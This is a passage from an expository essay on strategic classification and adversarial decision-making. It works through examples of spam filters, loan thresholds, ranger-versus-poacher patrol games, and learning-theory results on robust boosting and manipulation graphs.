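The spam experiment in the same 2015 paper used such a rule. Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 most informative of the 60 features in the Apontador data and gave each a rough cost. They assigned high costs to removing a link or phone number and to gaining followers, and low costs to adding words or capital letters. Their classifier ranked reviews by the weighted sum of these costs. In the tests, the simulated spammers' true costs also included a squared-distance term that the classifier ignored, and random noise made the classifier's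 cost weights inaccurate.

They also tried a hybrid that comes closer to separation as the term is used here. It mixes the support vector machine's weights into the assumed costs. At one end of the range, the hybrid uses only the support vector machine's weights and changes only the threshold, so an ordinary model does the learning and the shifted threshold deals with the spammers. The hybrids often gave a better trade-off between accuracy and resistance to gaming than the pure cost rule. All of these results depend on the costs being roughly linear, as Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2021 tests showed.

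### Costs that make the best rule hard to find

Many costs aren't separable. An applicant who can either take a course or pay for a fake certificate will choose whichever is cheaper, so his cost is the minimum of two separable costs. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to the minimum of k such costs. The rule then needs k thresholds, one for each cost, and accepts only people who pass them all. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with k. Any cost function on a finite set of inputs is the minimum of some number of separable ones, but that number can be as large as the square of the number of inputs.

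For general costs, finding the best deterministic rule is NP-hard, even if the decision-maker knows everyone's correct label. The proof uses a case in which each change costs either 1.5, which is low enough that people will make it, or 2.5, which is too high. If the rule accepts an input, everyone who can reach it at the lower cost gets accepted, including people the decision-maker wants to reject. Choosing inputs that let in the right people and keep out the rest is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

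This computational difficulty is sometimes a reason to prefer separation. It isn't an objection to separation itself, because the decision-maker in the theorem already has a perfect p(x), and a robust learner would have to solve the same problem during training. The theorem also concerns a level of precision that tightens as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point.

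Predicting even one person's response can be hard when the classifier is complicated. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) still describes computational intractability as the main obstacle to work on non-linear classifiers, and it approximates the response with standard optimisation methods. The same obstacle arises when a decision rule is a complicated function of x.

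### When raising the threshold is enough

The simplest form of separation keeps p(x) and changes only the threshold. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is optimal when the cost of changing features is outcome-monotonic. Let ℓ(x) be the probability that a person with features x has a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. (If p(x) is the probability of a bad outcome, ℓ(x) is 1 − p(x).) A cost is outcome-monotonic if moving to features with a lower ℓ has no cost, moving to features with a higher ℓ has some cost, and that cost rises with the distance between the two probabilities. Looking more creditworthy then always has a higher cost, whichever features a person changes.

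Under this condition any classifier is equivalent to a threshold on ℓ(x), for much the same reason as before. People aim for the accepted input with the lowest ℓ, because it is the cheapest to reach, so a bank may as well accept everyone above that level. If acceptance is worth 1 and a bank wants to be as accurate as possible, the best threshold τ* is the highest one that a person with ℓ = 0.5 can still afford to reach. Suppose raising ℓ costs 4 per unit, so that people can afford to raise it by 0.25. The bank sets its threshold at 0.75. Everyone whose true probability is at least 0.5 gets a loan, everyone else stays put, and the bank makes the same decisions as it would if no one could game the system. (If gaming is so cheap that people well below 0.5 can make themselves look certain to repay, there is no threshold high enough.)

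The website example violates the condition. An attacker can raise its chance of looking benign from 1.3% to 82.6% by faking m, which takes no effort. That is why the best threshold on the score had an error of 22% instead of 20%. The example of parents who buy books that go unread also violates the condition.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, describe a case in which features can have quite different prices and moving the threshold is still optimal. The probability of a good outcome has to rise with a weighted sum w · x, with no negative weights, and raising feature j by one unit costs α_j. Acceptance is worth β. Nobody gets any money back for lowering a feature. Each applicant then spends on the feature that raises the sum most cheaply, and can afford to raise it by at most

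β · max_j (w_j / α_j).

Suppose acceptance is worth 1, the weights are 2 and 1, and changing the features costs 4 and 1 per unit. Spending 1 on the more heavily weighted feature raises the weighted sum by 0.5, while spending it on the other raises the sum by 1. The decision-maker therefore keeps the ordinary weights and raises the threshold by 1. This accepts exactly the people who would have passed the original threshold without gaming, so the error is the same as if no one had responded. When people really do improve, the best threshold in the one-dimensional version of the problem lies somewhere between the ordinary one and the one for pure gaming.

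A small change in the cost function would break this result. The linear cost that Hardt and colleagues used adds up the changes in all features before setting negative totals to zero, so an applicant can offset an increase in one feature with a decrease in another. The applicant can then change those features a lot at no cost, and the best rule has to weight features by what they cost to change, not by how well they predict. A provider deciding whether it can keep its model's weights needs to know whether people can offset changes in this way.

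A similar result holds for linear classifiers when people can move in any direction and the cost is the straight-line distance. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) explains that everyone then moves straight towards the boundary, so the decision-maker only has to shift it by the maximum distance people will move. When the boundary is curved, people in different places move in different directions. Parts of the original boundary may stop having any effect, and some sets of people become impossible to single out. For example, no classifier can accept only the people inside a region smaller than the distance people will move.

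Strategic responses can remove all the benefit of having features. Suppose equal numbers of people stand at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on a line, only those at 0 are qualified, and everyone can move by up to 1. A classifier that accepts only 0 is perfect on clean data. Once people respond, a classifier that lets in the qualified must accept some point within 1 of 0, and every such point is also within 1 of at least one unqualified group. It therefore can't do better than rejecting everybody, which is right two-thirds of the time. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that such cases exist in any number of dimensions. Since no method can do better in these cases, separation loses nothing compared with robust learning.

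### Who pays for the higher threshold

Accuracy after gaming does not measure the cost to qualified people. In the bank example, an applicant with a true repayment probability of 0.6 got a loan at no cost when the threshold was 0.5. With the threshold at 0.75, she has to spend 0.6, more than half of what the loan is worth to her, to get the same loan. The bank gains because applicants whose true repayment probability is below 0.5 no longer get loans.

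Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost qualified people would have to incur to be accepted. They prove that, when costs are outcome-monotonic, any classifier that does better under gaming than the ordinary threshold also imposes a higher burden. This holds however the bank arrives at its classifier, so robust learning wouldn't avoid the added burden. They argue that most institutions should choose a threshold between the ordinary one and τ*, and that an institution could start at the ordinary threshold and raise it over time if people learn to game the system only gradually.

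Separation makes such compromises easy. The burden on a person with features x counts only if she is qualified, so its average is also linear in p(x). A bank can subtract this average from V(q), with any weight, and choose the threshold again using the same model. The guarantee changes only in that M may be larger, because the bank's objective now includes the burden on qualified applicants.

The burden also falls unevenly. In 2018 Milli and colleagues analysed 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold left more of them needing to raise their scores. The difference in average burden between the two groups grew as the threshold rose, at every cost per point they tried, and grew faster when they assumed that raising a score was harder for black borrowers. The scores and repayments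 were real, but the study assumed that cost rises linearly with the points gained, and nobody in the data was responding to a new threshold.

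## Can a more accurate prediction lead to a worse decision?

The 2Mε bound on the loss from errors in p(x) assumes that spammers' responses don't depend on p(x). This is reasonable for spam because a spammer already knows that he is a spammer, so the true share of spam among messages like his doesn't change what he wants to do. The assumption is less reasonable when the defender has to predict something the opponent is trying to get.

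*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a ranger who plans patrols against poachers. She predicts where the elephants are, and in the worst case the poachers already know where they are. The poachers also know how often she patrols each area, so this is a Stackelberg game with the ranger as leader.

In predict-then-optimise, the ranger fits a model for accuracy and then chooses the best patrol as if the model's predictions were true. This is the counterpart of separation, because the learner ignores the poachers. In end-to-end training, the learner instead adjusts the model to maximise the payoff from the resulting patrols, even if the predictions become less accurate. This makes the poachers' response part of the learner's objective.

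### Two waterholes

Suppose there are 12 elephants at a northern waterhole and 4 at a southern one. Each day a ranger patrols one waterhole and poachers visit one. If she catches them, she gains a point for every elephant at the waterhole they visit, and if she doesn't, she loses the same number. The poachers gain a point for every elephant there if they get away and lose 2 points if she catches them. Handina and colleagues use payoffs of this form in their experiments.

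If the ranger spends a fraction a of her days in the north, the poachers expect 12(1 − a) − 2a from going north and 4a − 2(1 − a) from going south. The two payoffs are equal at a = 0.7. When a is lower, the poachers go north and she earns 12(2a − 1), which rises to 4.8 at a = 0.7. When a is higher, they go south and she earns 4(1 − 2a), which is about −1.6 just above 0.7. Her best plan is to patrol the north on 70% of days, the most she can without driving the poachers south.

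Now suppose she knows there are 16 elephants but has to predict how many are in the north. If she predicts n, then by the same calculation she should patrol the north on (n + 2)/20 of days.

| Prediction (north, south) | Days in the north | Where the poachers go | Ranger's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4 (correct) | 70% | north | 4.8 |
| 13, 3 | 75% | south | −2.0 |
| 10, 6 | 60% | north | 2.4 |

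The second prediction is wrong by one elephant at each waterhole and the third by two, but acting on the third yields 4.4 more points. A learner that minimises prediction error would choose the second.

### Why the payoff jumps

The ranger's plan changes gradually with her prediction, but the poachers' choice changes abruptly. At 70% they are indifferent between the waterholes, but her payoff differs by 6.4 points depending on which they choose. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a simpler game with the same pattern, in which the leader's payoff rises to 3.5 at the point where the follower is indifferent and falls to about 1.5 just beyond it. In both games, the leader's best plan is exactly at the point of indifference, assuming, as is usual, that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers.

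So more data may not help. Suppose the ranger's estimate is equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low. However small the error, she has about a 50% chance of patrolling the north too often and losing about 6.4 points, so her average loss stays near 3.2. She can fix this without changing the learner by patrolling the north a little less than the prediction suggests. If she patrols there on 68% of days, she loses about 0.5 points when the prediction is correct, but she is protected against small overestimates.

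The payoff jumps only because the ranger's interests and the poachers' aren't exactly opposed. In a zero-sum game, she is indifferent whenever the poachers are. If she gains or loses one point per elephant and the poachers' payoff is the negative of hers, a prediction within ε of the truth in every area lowers her payoff by at most 2ε.

A more accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision. Handina and colleagues prove this with a zero-sum game between a ranger and poachers over nine areas. One area has three elephants, six have one each, and two have none. If the ranger predicts one elephant in every area, she patrols them all equally, the poachers go to the area with three, and she loses about 2.3 points. If she predicts nine elephants in that area and none elsewhere, she patrols it more than half the time, the poachers go to an area with one elephant, and she loses at most 1 point. The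 second prediction is much less accurate on any standard measure that treats the areas alike.

This mismatch between accuracy and payoff can also occur when a decision-maker acts alone, although Handina and colleagues claim it has no analogue there. For the earlier messages with a 0.51 probability of being spam, an estimate of 0.9 would have led to the right decision, while the much closer estimate of 0.4999 led to the wrong one. But that mistake does almost no harm, because blocking and delivering the message are nearly equal in value. When there is an opponent, an equally small error can cause a large loss.

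### Whether a false prediction can beat the truth

Handina and colleagues also prove that in some games a player does better with a false prediction than with the true one. This would be a more serious objection to accuracy, but it doesn't apply to the ranger. If she knows the true numbers, she picks the patrol that pays most once the poachers have responded to those numbers. A false prediction can only lead her to some other patrol, which she could have chosen anyway. (Ties are an exception. If indifferent poachers went south, patrolling the north on exactly 70% of days would pay −1.6, and a slightly low prediction would do better than the truth.)

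The proof, in the paper's appendix, uses a Nash equilibrium instead. In its example, two players choose numbers a and b between 0 and 1. The first player's payoff is b − (a − b)²/2, and the second player's best response is always b = a/2 + 1/4. If the first player knows the truth and plays the Nash equilibrium, both choose 1/2 and he earns 0.5. If he wrongly believes that any choice below 3/4 would be disastrous, he chooses 3/4, the second player responds with 5/8, and he earns about 0.62.

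But the second player responds to what the first actually does. If the first player knows the truth and accounts for this response, he commits to a = 1 and earns about 0.72. The false belief helps him only because it partly makes up for planning as though his choice had no effect on the other player.

### How many plans are near a switch

Another of Handina and colleagues' theorems concerns how often a small change in the leader's plan would change the follower's response. Each player has N actions, and every action of the follower is a best response to some plan. They also assume that each follower action b has a matching leader action, which the leader must use with probability at least 2c/N whenever b is the best response. Here c is a constant no larger than 1/2. If the leader's plan is drawn uniformly at random, the probability that it lies within a distance c/N of a plan with a different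 best response is at least

1 − (1 − c√2/N)^(N−1).

With c = 1/2, this bound is 35% for two actions and 48% for nine, and it approaches 51% as N grows.

Handina and colleagues point out that the theorem is about plans, not payoffs. Being near a switch is dangerous only if the leader's payoff changes sharply there, which it never does in a zero-sum game. The theorem also describes randomly chosen plans, but a leader chooses her plan deliberately and, like the ranger, may want to be exactly at a switch.

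The assumption about matching actions also fails in an ordinary patrol game with three or more areas, although Handina and colleagues call it mild for security games. If nobody patrols the most valuable area, the poachers go there, and the ranger could be spending all her time in any one of the others, so there is no single action that she must be using. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two games in the paper's experiments.

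### Elephants and subway stations

The first game uses GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Handina and colleagues divided the park into nine areas and tested the ranger's patrols on 396 days in 2013 and 2014. The second game treats 123 Manhattan subway stations as targets, and a station is worth more to an attacker when it has more passengers. They tested it on 1,098 eight-hour periods in 2024. In both games, simulated attackers knew the true numbers and the defender's plan.

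They compared four ways of training the same neural network:

- Predict-then-optimise trains only for accuracy.
- The checkpoint method also trains for accuracy, but at regular intervals it measures the defender's payoff on held-out data and keeps the version that pays best.
- The KKT method (named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained optimisation problem) works out how a small change in the prediction would change the best patrol, and adjusts the network to raise the defender's payoff.
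- The hybrid method alternates between accuracy training and the KKT method, and goes back to the best version so far whenever a stage of training doesn't improve on it.

The KKT method holds the attacker's target fixed during each adjustment, which can be misleading near points where the attacker switches targets. In the waterhole game, moving one predicted elephant from south to north adds 1.2 points to the ranger's payoff as long as the poachers go north. The method therefore keeps raising the northern prediction until it passes 12 and the poachers go south. The hybrid's accuracy training can move the network away from such points, and its checkpoints discard changes that turn out badly.

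The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations after the ± signs. Higher payoffs are better, and the error is the average absolute error per area or station.

| Method | Elephants: payoff | Elephants: error | Subway: payoff | Subway: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-optimise | −0.831 ± 0.005 | 0.110 ± 0.005 | −13.611 ± 0.210 | 0.409 ± 0.009 |
| Checkpoint | −0.785 ± 0.009 | 0.118 ± 0.006 | −13.160 ± 0.355 | 0.559 ± 0.062 |
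| KKT | −0.404 ± 0.483 | 0.433 ± 0.159 | −12.829 ± 0.465 | 1.104 ± 0.467 |
| Hybrid | −0.173 ± 0.013 | 0.458 ± 0.107 | −12.578 ± 0.383 | 0.736 ± 0.028 |

On the elephant data, the hybrid reduced the ranger's average loss by 79%, although its prediction error was about four times as large. On the subway data, it reduced the loss by about 8%. Both reductions are well above the variation between training runs, but the KKT method alone varied so much between runs on the elephant data that its standard deviation exceeds its average gain. Because each game had a single test period, the standard deviations reflect only the randomness of training, not how much the results would vary in another year or park.

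The checkpoint method interferes least with learning, since it uses the adversary only to choose between versions of an ordinary model. It achieved 44% of the hybrid's gain on the subway data but only 7% on the elephant data. The comparison between objectives doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, also differed. On the subway data, the rate was 20 times higher for predict-then-optimise than for the hybrid.

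No method won every time. Handina and colleagues also built artificial games with 100 areas and found cases that favoured each of the four methods. Predict-then-optimise did best in a game with two separate herds of unequal size, where identifying the larger herd mattered most. They list two main limitations. The paper assumes that attackers always know the true state, but real attackers may have to estimate it too. It is also not yet known exactly when end-to-end training will do better than predict-then-optimise.

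### Learning how attackers behave

A defender may instead know what each target is worth to her and need to predict how attackers will behave. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) compared the same two approaches for this problem. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) proved guarantees for defenders who first learn a model of the attacker and then plan against it. These guarantees limit the defender's loss for a given level of model error, but two models with the same error can still lead to very different losses.

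Perrault and colleagues show how much a defender's losses can differ between equally accurate predictions. Suppose two targets are worth 0.7 and 0.3 to an attacker, and the defender loses 1 if either is hit. She has one patrol, which she divides between the targets in proportion to her estimates of their values to him. If she estimates 0.8 and 0.2, he attacks the second target and succeeds 80% of the time. If she estimates 0.6 and 0.4, he attacks the first and succeeds 40% of the time. Both estimates are off by 0.1 on each target, but her expected loss is twice as large with the first. If the game were zero-sum, her expected losses would be 0.24 and 0.28, so the difference would be much smaller and the first estimate would be better.

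In their experiments, attackers were not perfectly rational. They attacked target i with probability proportional to

exp(w · p_i + φ(y_i)),

where p_i is how often the defender covers the target, w is a negative number, and φ(y_i) is how attractive its features y_i make it. These attackers move gradually from one target to another as coverage changes, so the defender's payoff doesn't jump.

End-to-end training, unlike accuracy training, requires knowing where attackers would have gone under new patrols, but old records show only where they went under the old ones. Perrault and colleagues solve this by relying on the separate roles of coverage and attractiveness in the formula. The learner works out from past attacks how attractive each target was, then recalculates the attack probabilities for any new level of coverage. This requires a value for w, which they supplied to all the methods.

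In the 2019 simulations, end-to-end training did better than the ordinary approach when data were scarce. Its advantage was statistically significant with up to 10 observed attacks per training game, for both 8 and 24 targets. The advantage had disappeared by 12 attacks with 8 targets and by 14 with 24. The ordinary approach caught up because it could recover the attacker's true behaviour once it had enough attacks to learn from.

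They also used records from an earlier study in which people played the attacker. With 24 targets, end-to-end training did significantly better in most comparisons. Its largest reported improvement was 66%, with one attack per training game, but this fell just short of significance. With 8 targets, most differences were not significant, and the ordinary approach did better with only five training games. This time the ordinary approach didn't catch up as data increased. Perrault and colleagues suggest that people also responded to things the model couldn't represent, such as where a target appeared on the screen.

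The end-to-end models predicted people's behavior less accurately than ordinarily trained models, with a prediction loss 2–20% higher. In simulations, their errors were smaller on the targets that contributed most to the defender's payoff and larger on the rest. The ordinarily trained models' errors were unrelated to a target's importance.

### When it is better to estimate first

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves when each approach performs best in problems without an opponent. Estimate-then-optimise fits a probability model by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable), then chooses the best decision under that model. Integrated estimation chooses the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on past data.

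The result depends on whether the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution. Suppose a newsagent needs to know how many newspapers will cover demand on 90% of days. If demand follows a normal distribution, estimating its mean and spread from all the data gives the most precise answer. But if demand is skewed, the best-fitting normal distribution can give the wrong number however much data he has. With integrated estimation, he would choose the parameters that get that number right, even if the overall fit is worse.

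Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that with a well-specified model and enough data, estimating first is no more likely than integrated estimation to exceed any given level of loss. This is because no standard estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood in large samples. If the model is misspecified, estimating first does no better than integrated estimation in the limit of infinite data, and usually does worse.

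Real models are rarely exactly right. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that estimating first can still have the advantage when the model is nearly right, because it makes very large losses less likely. According to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the better method depends on how large the misspecification is compared with the noise in the data. When the two are similar, estimating first has less variance but more bias than integrated estimation, so neither is always better. More data reduces the noise but not the misspecification, so a slightly wrong model can be good enough for a small sample but not for a large one.

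This fits part of what Perrault and colleagues found. The ordinary approach caught up with end-to-end training when simulated attackers followed the formula that the learner assumed, but not when the attackers were human and didn't follow it exactly. However, the theorems apply to large samples, so they don't explain why end-to-end training did better in simulations with little data.

They also don't settle the ranger's problem. The 2023 theorem on well-specified models requires the expected cost and the best decision to change smoothly, but her payoff jumps at the plan she wants to use. Even with a well-specified model and ample data, she will still lose 3.2 points on average if she plans as if her estimate were exact.

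### What the ranger needs to predict

The value of a blocking rule was linear in p(x) because p(x) affected the weight on each response but not the responses themselves. The ranger's problem is different because the number of elephants affects the poachers' payoffs, and so can change where they attack. The value of a patrol is therefore not linear in the number of elephants, and knowing the average number isn't enough to choose the best patrol.

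Suppose a survey leaves her with two equally likely possibilities, 10 elephants in the north and 6 in the south, or 14 and 2. The averages are 12 and 4, so under predict-then-optimise she patrols the north on 70% of days. In the first case the poachers go south and she loses 2.4. In the second they go north and she gains 5.6. Her average payoff is 1.6, even though she predicted the average elephant numbers perfectly. Patrolling the north on either 60% or 80% of days would give her an average payoff of 2.4.

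End-to-end training could reach 2.4 by predicting 10 and 6, or 14 and 2, instead of the averages. But an ordinary learner can do equally well if it reports both possibilities and their probabilities. Let π(s) be the probability of state s, and let U(a, s) be what patrol a earns after the poachers respond to it in that state. The ranger then chooses a to maximise

V(a) = Σ_s π(s) · U(a, s).

This is linear in π(s), so the separation again loses nothing if the probabilities are right, and a bound like 2Mε applies if they are wrong. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) also distinguish linear objectives, which require only an average, from nonlinear ones, which generally require the whole distribution. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) uses this kind of calculation for a leader who knows how likely each type of follower is but not which ones she faces.

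Handina and colleagues didn't test this alternative, since all four of their methods predict a single number for each area. Perrault and colleagues asked whether end-to-end training has an advantage because it copes better with uncertainty about the attacker. They found that the advantage was larger when there was less uncertainty, which counts against that explanation, at least for attackers who respond gradually.

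Predicting a whole distribution is also harder. Fifteen elephants can be spread over nine areas in 490,314 ways, so in practice the ranger would have to plan for a sample of likely arrangements.

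## Can an ordinary learning algorithm be reused unchanged?

Retraining with RAD leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, but in the two-word example it stopped at a filter that was worse than no filter. For many problems, learning theorists have found procedures with stronger guarantees. These procedures choose the data for each run of an unchanged learner and combine the resulting models. Some need an enormous number of runs, and the procedures work differently for attackers than for applicants.

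The theorems use three measures of difficulty. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two applicants and rejects the higher. A class is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. When cases arrive one at a time, the Littlestone dimension is the smallest upper bound on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

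Most of these results also assume that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes even after everyone has responded. The two-word batch violates this assumption because some legitimate messages contain exactly the same words as the spam.

### Boosting against every disguise

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) describes a procedure that uses any learner that works on ordinary data and a list of every permitted change to each training example. The procedure adds all the altered versions to the data with their original labels, then applies boosting, a standard way to combine many mediocre models into a good one. It trains the learner on a small random sample of the enlarged data, reduces the weight of the examples that the resulting model classifies correctly, and repeats. After enough rounds, at least five-ninths of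 the models are right about each example in the enlarged data, so a majority vote correctly classifies every altered version of every training example.

This guarantee doesn't yet cover new messages. With a billion disguises per message, the vote might need so many models that it memorises the training data. The procedure therefore puts a second boosting loop around the first. Each round of the outer loop picks a small set of original messages, runs the whole inner loop on all their disguises, and shifts weight towards the disguises that still get through. The procedure then picks a few of the resulting classifiers at random and combines them by vote. The final classifier is determined by a small number of original messages, and that number doesn't depend on how many disguises there are. A classifier determined by so few messages is unlikely to be right about all the others by luck, so the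 sample complexity doesn't depend on the number of disguises either.

The number of training runs does depend on it. If there are m training messages and at most |U| permitted changes to each, the number of runs grows with

(log m + log |U|)².

Suppose a spammer can add or remove any of 30 words, so that each of 1,000 messages has about a billion disguises. The enlarged data then contain about a trillion messages. With the constants in the proof, each loop takes up to about 3,100 rounds, for a total of up to nearly 10 million training runs. One more word would double the number of disguises but add only 78 rounds to each loop.

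No procedure that relies only on an ordinary learner can avoid the logarithm. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some problems it needs at least

log |U| / log(2/ε)

runs, where ε is the error it is aiming for. The proof uses an unhelpful learner. Each model it returns is accurate enough on the data for that run, but still misclassifies a small share of the disguises that the previous model got wrong, so it takes many runs to correct them all. With a billion disguises and an error of 1%, the formula gives about four runs. The upper and lower bounds match only up to the square, and four is so far from 10 million that together they say little about how many runs a provider would need in practice.

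A provider can avoid listing the disguises if its learner works online, updating after each mistake and never making more than M mistakes in total. It then needs only a search that takes the current filter and a message, and either finds a disguise that gets through or confirms that there is none. Each disguise it finds is one of the learner's M mistakes. To reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, the provider needs at most

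2(M/ε) · log(M/δ)

messages, and no more than that many searches or calls to the learner. Suppose the right filter blocks any message that contains at least one word from an unknown blacklist, and there are 30 words in all. M is then 30, and a 5% error with 95% confidence takes at most about 7,700 of each. RAD uses the same kind of search but accepts any learner. Montasser and colleagues show that without a limit on mistakes, a procedure may need as many searches as there are disguises.

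### Why the answer may lie outside the class

A vote among linear filters usually has a boundary that no single linear filter could have, so the procedure can return a classifier outside the class it was meant to learn. Montasser and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, whatever changes the attacker can make, but that the learner may have to return a classifier outside the class. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, note that this can be necessary even for a class with a VC dimension of at most 1.

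Suppose there are 300 spam templates, and for every choice of 100 of them, the class contains one filter with blind spots for exactly those 100. For each blind spot, the filter lets through a single disguise, which every other filter blocks. Spammers use only 200 of the templates, so the filter whose blind spots are the other 100 stops them completely.

A provider that has seen 100 of these templates can choose a filter with no blind spots among them, but it can't tell which half of the other 200 the spammers use. Any filter it picks will have blind spots for an average of 50 of the 200 templates in use, so spammers can get past it with a quarter of their templates. If all these numbers were ten times larger, a provider that had seen 1,000 templates would do no better. But a majority vote among any three filters blocks all the spam, because each disguise gets past at most one of them.

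Methods that return a single model of a fixed type, such as the integer program for linear filters or RAD with a linear learner, can fail on problems that a vote among models of that type would solve.

### Applicants who want to be accepted

Every disguised version of a spam message is still spam, so the boosting procedure can label it as spam. The sets of features an applicant can present are harder to label. If an applicant can present any of five sets, the classifier has to reject all five when the applicant is unqualified, but it needs to accept only one when the applicant is qualified, and the data don't show which one.

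*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) represents applicants' options as a manipulation graph. Each point in the graph is a set of features, and an arrow from x to x' means that someone with features x can present x'. A move is either possible or impossible, with no degrees of difficulty in between. Applicants move only if the classifier rejects their current features and accepts others they can present. The out-degree k is the largest number of arrows leaving any point.

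Cohen and colleagues prove that if k is finite, every class that is learnable without gaming is still learnable with it, and the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly log k. A counting argument shows why the increase is so small. Take a class with a VC dimension of 1, and suppose that each of n applicants can move to 1,000 other points. Including the starting points, there are at most 1,001n points. A class with a VC dimension of 1 can label N points in at most N + 1 ways, so it can produce at most 1,001n + 1 different patterns of acceptance. Accepting n applicants in every possible combination would take 2^n patterns, which exceeds 1,001n + 1 once n reaches 14, so the VC dimension after gaming is at most 13.

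This theorem is about how much data the learner needs, and the learner can't reuse the ordinary algorithm unchanged. It has to minimise the errors that remain after applicants have changed their features, as SERM does. It also needs to know applicants' true features. A lender can find these out by accepting everyone for a while, so that nobody has a reason to change them, but it will then lend to people who don't repay.

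### One expert for each guess

Cohen and colleagues do reuse an ordinary algorithm when applicants arrive one at a time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) extends this method to applicants who may change their features even when it doesn't help them, perhaps because they are mistaken about the current rule. The procedure runs many copies of an ordinary online learner, called experts. Each expert learns from a different guess about what an applicant would have presented under the right rule.

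Suppose a loan form asks a question with three possible answers, A, B and C, and applicants can also leave it blank. The manipulation graph has four points, with arrows from A, B and C to "blank". The right rule accepts exactly one of the four points, B, but the lender doesn't know which one it is. The ordinary learner rejects everyone until it learns that some point is good, and from then on accepts only that point. Without gaming, it would make at most one mistake.

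The lender starts with one expert, which has a weight of 1 and rejects everyone. A qualified applicant whose true answer is B leaves the question blank. The lender rejects her and later learns that she would have repaid. It can't tell whether her true answer was A, B or C, or whether she really had nothing to enter. Applicants in these positions could have presented A, B, C or a blank, so the lender lists all four points. The right rule must accept at least one of them. The lender therefore replaces the expert with four copies and updates each with a different point labelled as good. It divides half of the old expert's weight among the copies, so each gets 1/8.

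For the next applicant, the lender accepts a point if the experts that accept it hold at least 1/(2K) of the total weight, where

K = (k_out + 1)(k_in + 1).

Here k_out and k_in are the largest numbers of arrows leaving and entering any point, counting staying put as an arrow. In this graph they are 2 and 4, so K is 15. Each point is accepted by experts holding a quarter of the total weight, well above the required 1/30, so the lender now accepts everyone. If an unqualified applicant gets a loan with answer A, the lender counts this as a mistake by the expert that accepted A and halves its weight. The expert that accepts B makes no more mistakes and keeps its weight.

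This method limits the lender's mistakes on any graph. One expert always receives the right guesses, so it makes no more than M mistakes, the ordinary learner's limit, and its weight never falls below (1/(2K))^M. Each mistake the lender makes reduces the total weight by at least a fraction 1/(4K). Since the total can't fall below the weight of that one expert, the lender makes at most

4K · ln(2K) · M

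mistakes. For the loan form this is about 204, which is a very weak guarantee. A lender who tried the four possible rules in turn, and dropped each one after its first mistake, would make at most three. The reduction is useful only when there are far too many rules to try.

Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants who can't get accepted always stay where they are. Under that assumption, the lender would have seen the answer B and needed only two experts, one for B and one for "blank". The limit on mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to k_out. When applicants may also make pointless moves, the limit grows roughly in proportion to k_out · k_in. Both papers show that no deterministic learner can do much better in the worst case.

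Pointless moves are more likely when the lender keeps its rule secret. Shao and colleagues study applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules. The lender has to keep each rule in place long enough for applicants' impression to reflect it. If each rule counts 10% less than the one after it, the lender waits for 12 mistakes before it updates the learner. Hiding the rule therefore increases the number of mistakes in the worst case, but the proof doesn't show that secrecy hurts an ordinary lender, because it lets an adversary choose the applicants and their order.

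### A simple class that no one can learn

With continuous features, applicants can choose from infinitely many points, so k is infinite and Cohen and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. Filmus and colleagues prove that gaming can then make an easy class impossible to learn, even with only one feature that everyone can change by the same amount.

A simplified version of their example has three applicants, at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓ on a line, who can each move by up to ⅓. Each possible group of applicants has its own rule, which accepts one point within reach of each member and no other points. The digits after the decimal point record who is in the group. The rule for the first and third applicants accepts only 1.101 and 3.101, and the rule for the first and second accepts only 1.110 and 2.110.

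No two rules accept the same point, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. But once applicants can move, the eight rules produce all eight possible combinations of acceptances and rejections for the three applicants. With n applicants, the same construction needs 2^n rules and produces every combination of acceptances and rejections. Filmus and colleagues use this idea to build a single class with a VC dimension of 1 whose strategic version has an infinite VC dimension, however short the distance applicants can move.

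Choosing a rule from outside the class helped with spam, where the true labels of unaltered messages followed some filter in a simple class, but it doesn't help here. An applicant is qualified if she can reach a point that the right rule accepts, so any group of applicants could be the qualified ones. A learner therefore can't use the labels of the applicants it has seen to infer anything about the others. Separating learning from adversarial reasoning doesn't avoid this problem, because a learner that estimates p(x) from ungamed data faces the same arbitrary labels.

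### Rules with a simple geometry
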